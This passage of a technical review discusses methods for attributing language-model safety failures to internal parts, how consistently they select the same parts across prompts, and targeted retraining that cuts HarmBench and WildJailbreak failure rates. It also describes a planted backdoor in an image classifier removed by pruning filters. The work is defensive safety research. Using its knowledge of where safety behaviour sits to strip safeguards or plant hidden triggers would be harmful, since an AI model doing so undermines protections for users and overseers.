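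Matryoshka attribution doesn't produce shares either, because adding the same number to every score leaves the ordering unchanged. Its benchmark result of 5.6 also shows why shares would be hard to interpret. A result of 1 would mean that the selected parts, on average, produce as strong a preference for the right answer as the whole model does. A result well above 1 means that they produce a stronger preference, so some of the parts left out must weaken it. Shares that added up to the whole model's preference would therefore have to include large negative ones.

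Neuron Shapley values add up to whatever total the researcher chooses, including a count of failures. Calculating them for thousands of parts takes a lot of compute, even when the researcher only samples orders. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a formula for attention heads that takes less compute. It adds a head's own dividend to half the dividend of each pair that includes the head, and ignores larger groups. The resulting values add up to the true total only if the larger groups' dividends sum to zero. They also divide up a measure of how varied the heads' behavior is, which may have little to do with failures.

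Component attribution by regression comes closest to testing whether effects add up. Its summed scores correlate with the output at 0.65, so they account for about 42% of the variation, compared with 12% for leave-one-out scores. That is impressive for a network with more than 22,000 parts, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

Even perfectly additive scores might not add up to the number of failures, because they usually divide a score gap rather than a count of failures. Suppose a model refuses a request because refusing scores 3 points higher than complying, and two parts contribute 2 points each to that gap. Removing either part leaves a gap of 1, so the model still refuses. Removing both brings the gap to −1, and the model complies. The contributions to the gap add up exactly, but two removals that cause no failures separately cause one together. A developer who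 wants to attribute failures therefore has to count them in each configuration, whether the components are inside a model or outside it.

### Different prompts, different parts

A safety test contains only a sample of the requests a model will receive, so an attribution is more useful if the method selects the same parts on other prompts. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, applied four older methods to ten sets of harmful requests. They measured overlap as the number of parts a method selected with all ten sets, divided by the number it selected with at least one.

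One method failed to identify a consistent set of layers. For the other three, the overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, although it was only 0.01 for one model. This measure is strict because a part missing from just one of the ten sets doesn't count as shared. If a method picked 1% of the parameters at random each time, the overlap would be almost zero, so even 0.28 means that the methods' selections were not random.

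Many of the shared parts were not specific to safety. When Li and colleagues excluded parts that also mattered for ordinary requests, the overlap fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 for two of the methods and to below 0.1 for the third. The overlap also depended on the source of the requests. In one model, adding another set of requests from the same source reduced the remaining overlap by 3.3%, while adding a set from a different source reduced it by 23.7%.

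*NeST* (2026) reports a much higher overlap, averaging 90.2%, between the safety neurons found with two sets of harmful prompts. It compares only two sets, which makes a high overlap easier to reach. It also selects neurons with a classifier, which can pick out a neuron that activates on harmful requests but has no effect on the response. The overlap therefore shows that the method finds much the same neurons each time, but it doesn't show that changing them would prevent failures.

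Li and colleagues did not test ESI. Qi and colleagues chose parameters with one set of harmful requests and measured failures on two others, which is reasonable evidence that the ranking works beyond the original prompts. Replacing the judge model changed the failure rates by at most 2.7 percentage points. Qi and colleagues don't report whether different prompts would have selected the same parameters. A developer may not need to know this, because two different selections could both lead to a successful repair, particularly if many parts have overlapping effects.

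### Repairs and their side effects

Qi and colleagues also used their ranking to repair models that had had no safety training. They trained only the top 1% of parameters on safe responses, for 100 steps. For comparison, they separately trained 1% of parameters chosen in other ways, and the whole model. The table gives the failure rates of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on two sets of harmful requests.

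| Parameters trained | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 62.5% |
| Random 1% | 32.7% | 55.1% |
| Top 1% by an older neuron ranking | 17.0% | 36.9% |
| Top 1% by ESI | 5.2% | 14.3% |
| All | 4.0% | 12.9% |

On HarmBench, training the top-ranked parameters prevented about four times as many failures as training the same number of random ones. It also left scores in mathematics, general knowledge and programming almost unchanged, while training the whole model lowered them. None of those three tests measures whether the repaired model refuses harmless requests more often, which is the most likely side effect of training on refusals.

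A developer can also use the ranking to decide which parameters to leave unchanged when teaching a model a new task, which often weakens its safety training. When Qi and colleagues trained a random 10% of a safety-trained Llama 3 model's parameters on mathematics problems, its HarmBench failure rate rose from 15.0% to 26.1%. When they trained the lowest-ranked 10% instead, it rose only to 15.6%, and the model became just as good at mathematics. They say such increases stay within 1%, but on WildJailbreak the increases were between 1.7 and 2.0 percentage points. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether freezing safety-related parts protects a model during later training, so this result may not extend to other rankings or training data.

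Removing parts can sometimes repair a network without retraining. Shah and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier, so that a small blue square made it mistake other objects for airplanes. Removing 25 filters, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84% and changed accuracy on other images by no more than one percentage point. In a face classifier, removing 26 filters raised accuracy for the group it had classified least accurately from 47% to 85%, but overall accuracy fell by 5%.

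To judge such side effects, a developer needs to know what removing any similar number of parts would do. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* finds the parts that matter most for creativity, removes them during tests of factual knowledge, and compares the change with the effects of removing 200 randomly chosen parts. A developer could make the same comparison using safety-related parts and tests of ordinary abilities.

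Qi and colleagues measured their repairs on models without filters or other safeguards. In a complete system, a filter might already stop many of the failures that retraining prevents, as with the thousand requests. The developer can treat the retrained 1% of parameters as one component, with its old values as the reference state, and test both the old and retrained values with and without the filter. This takes four configurations, however many parameters the repair changes.
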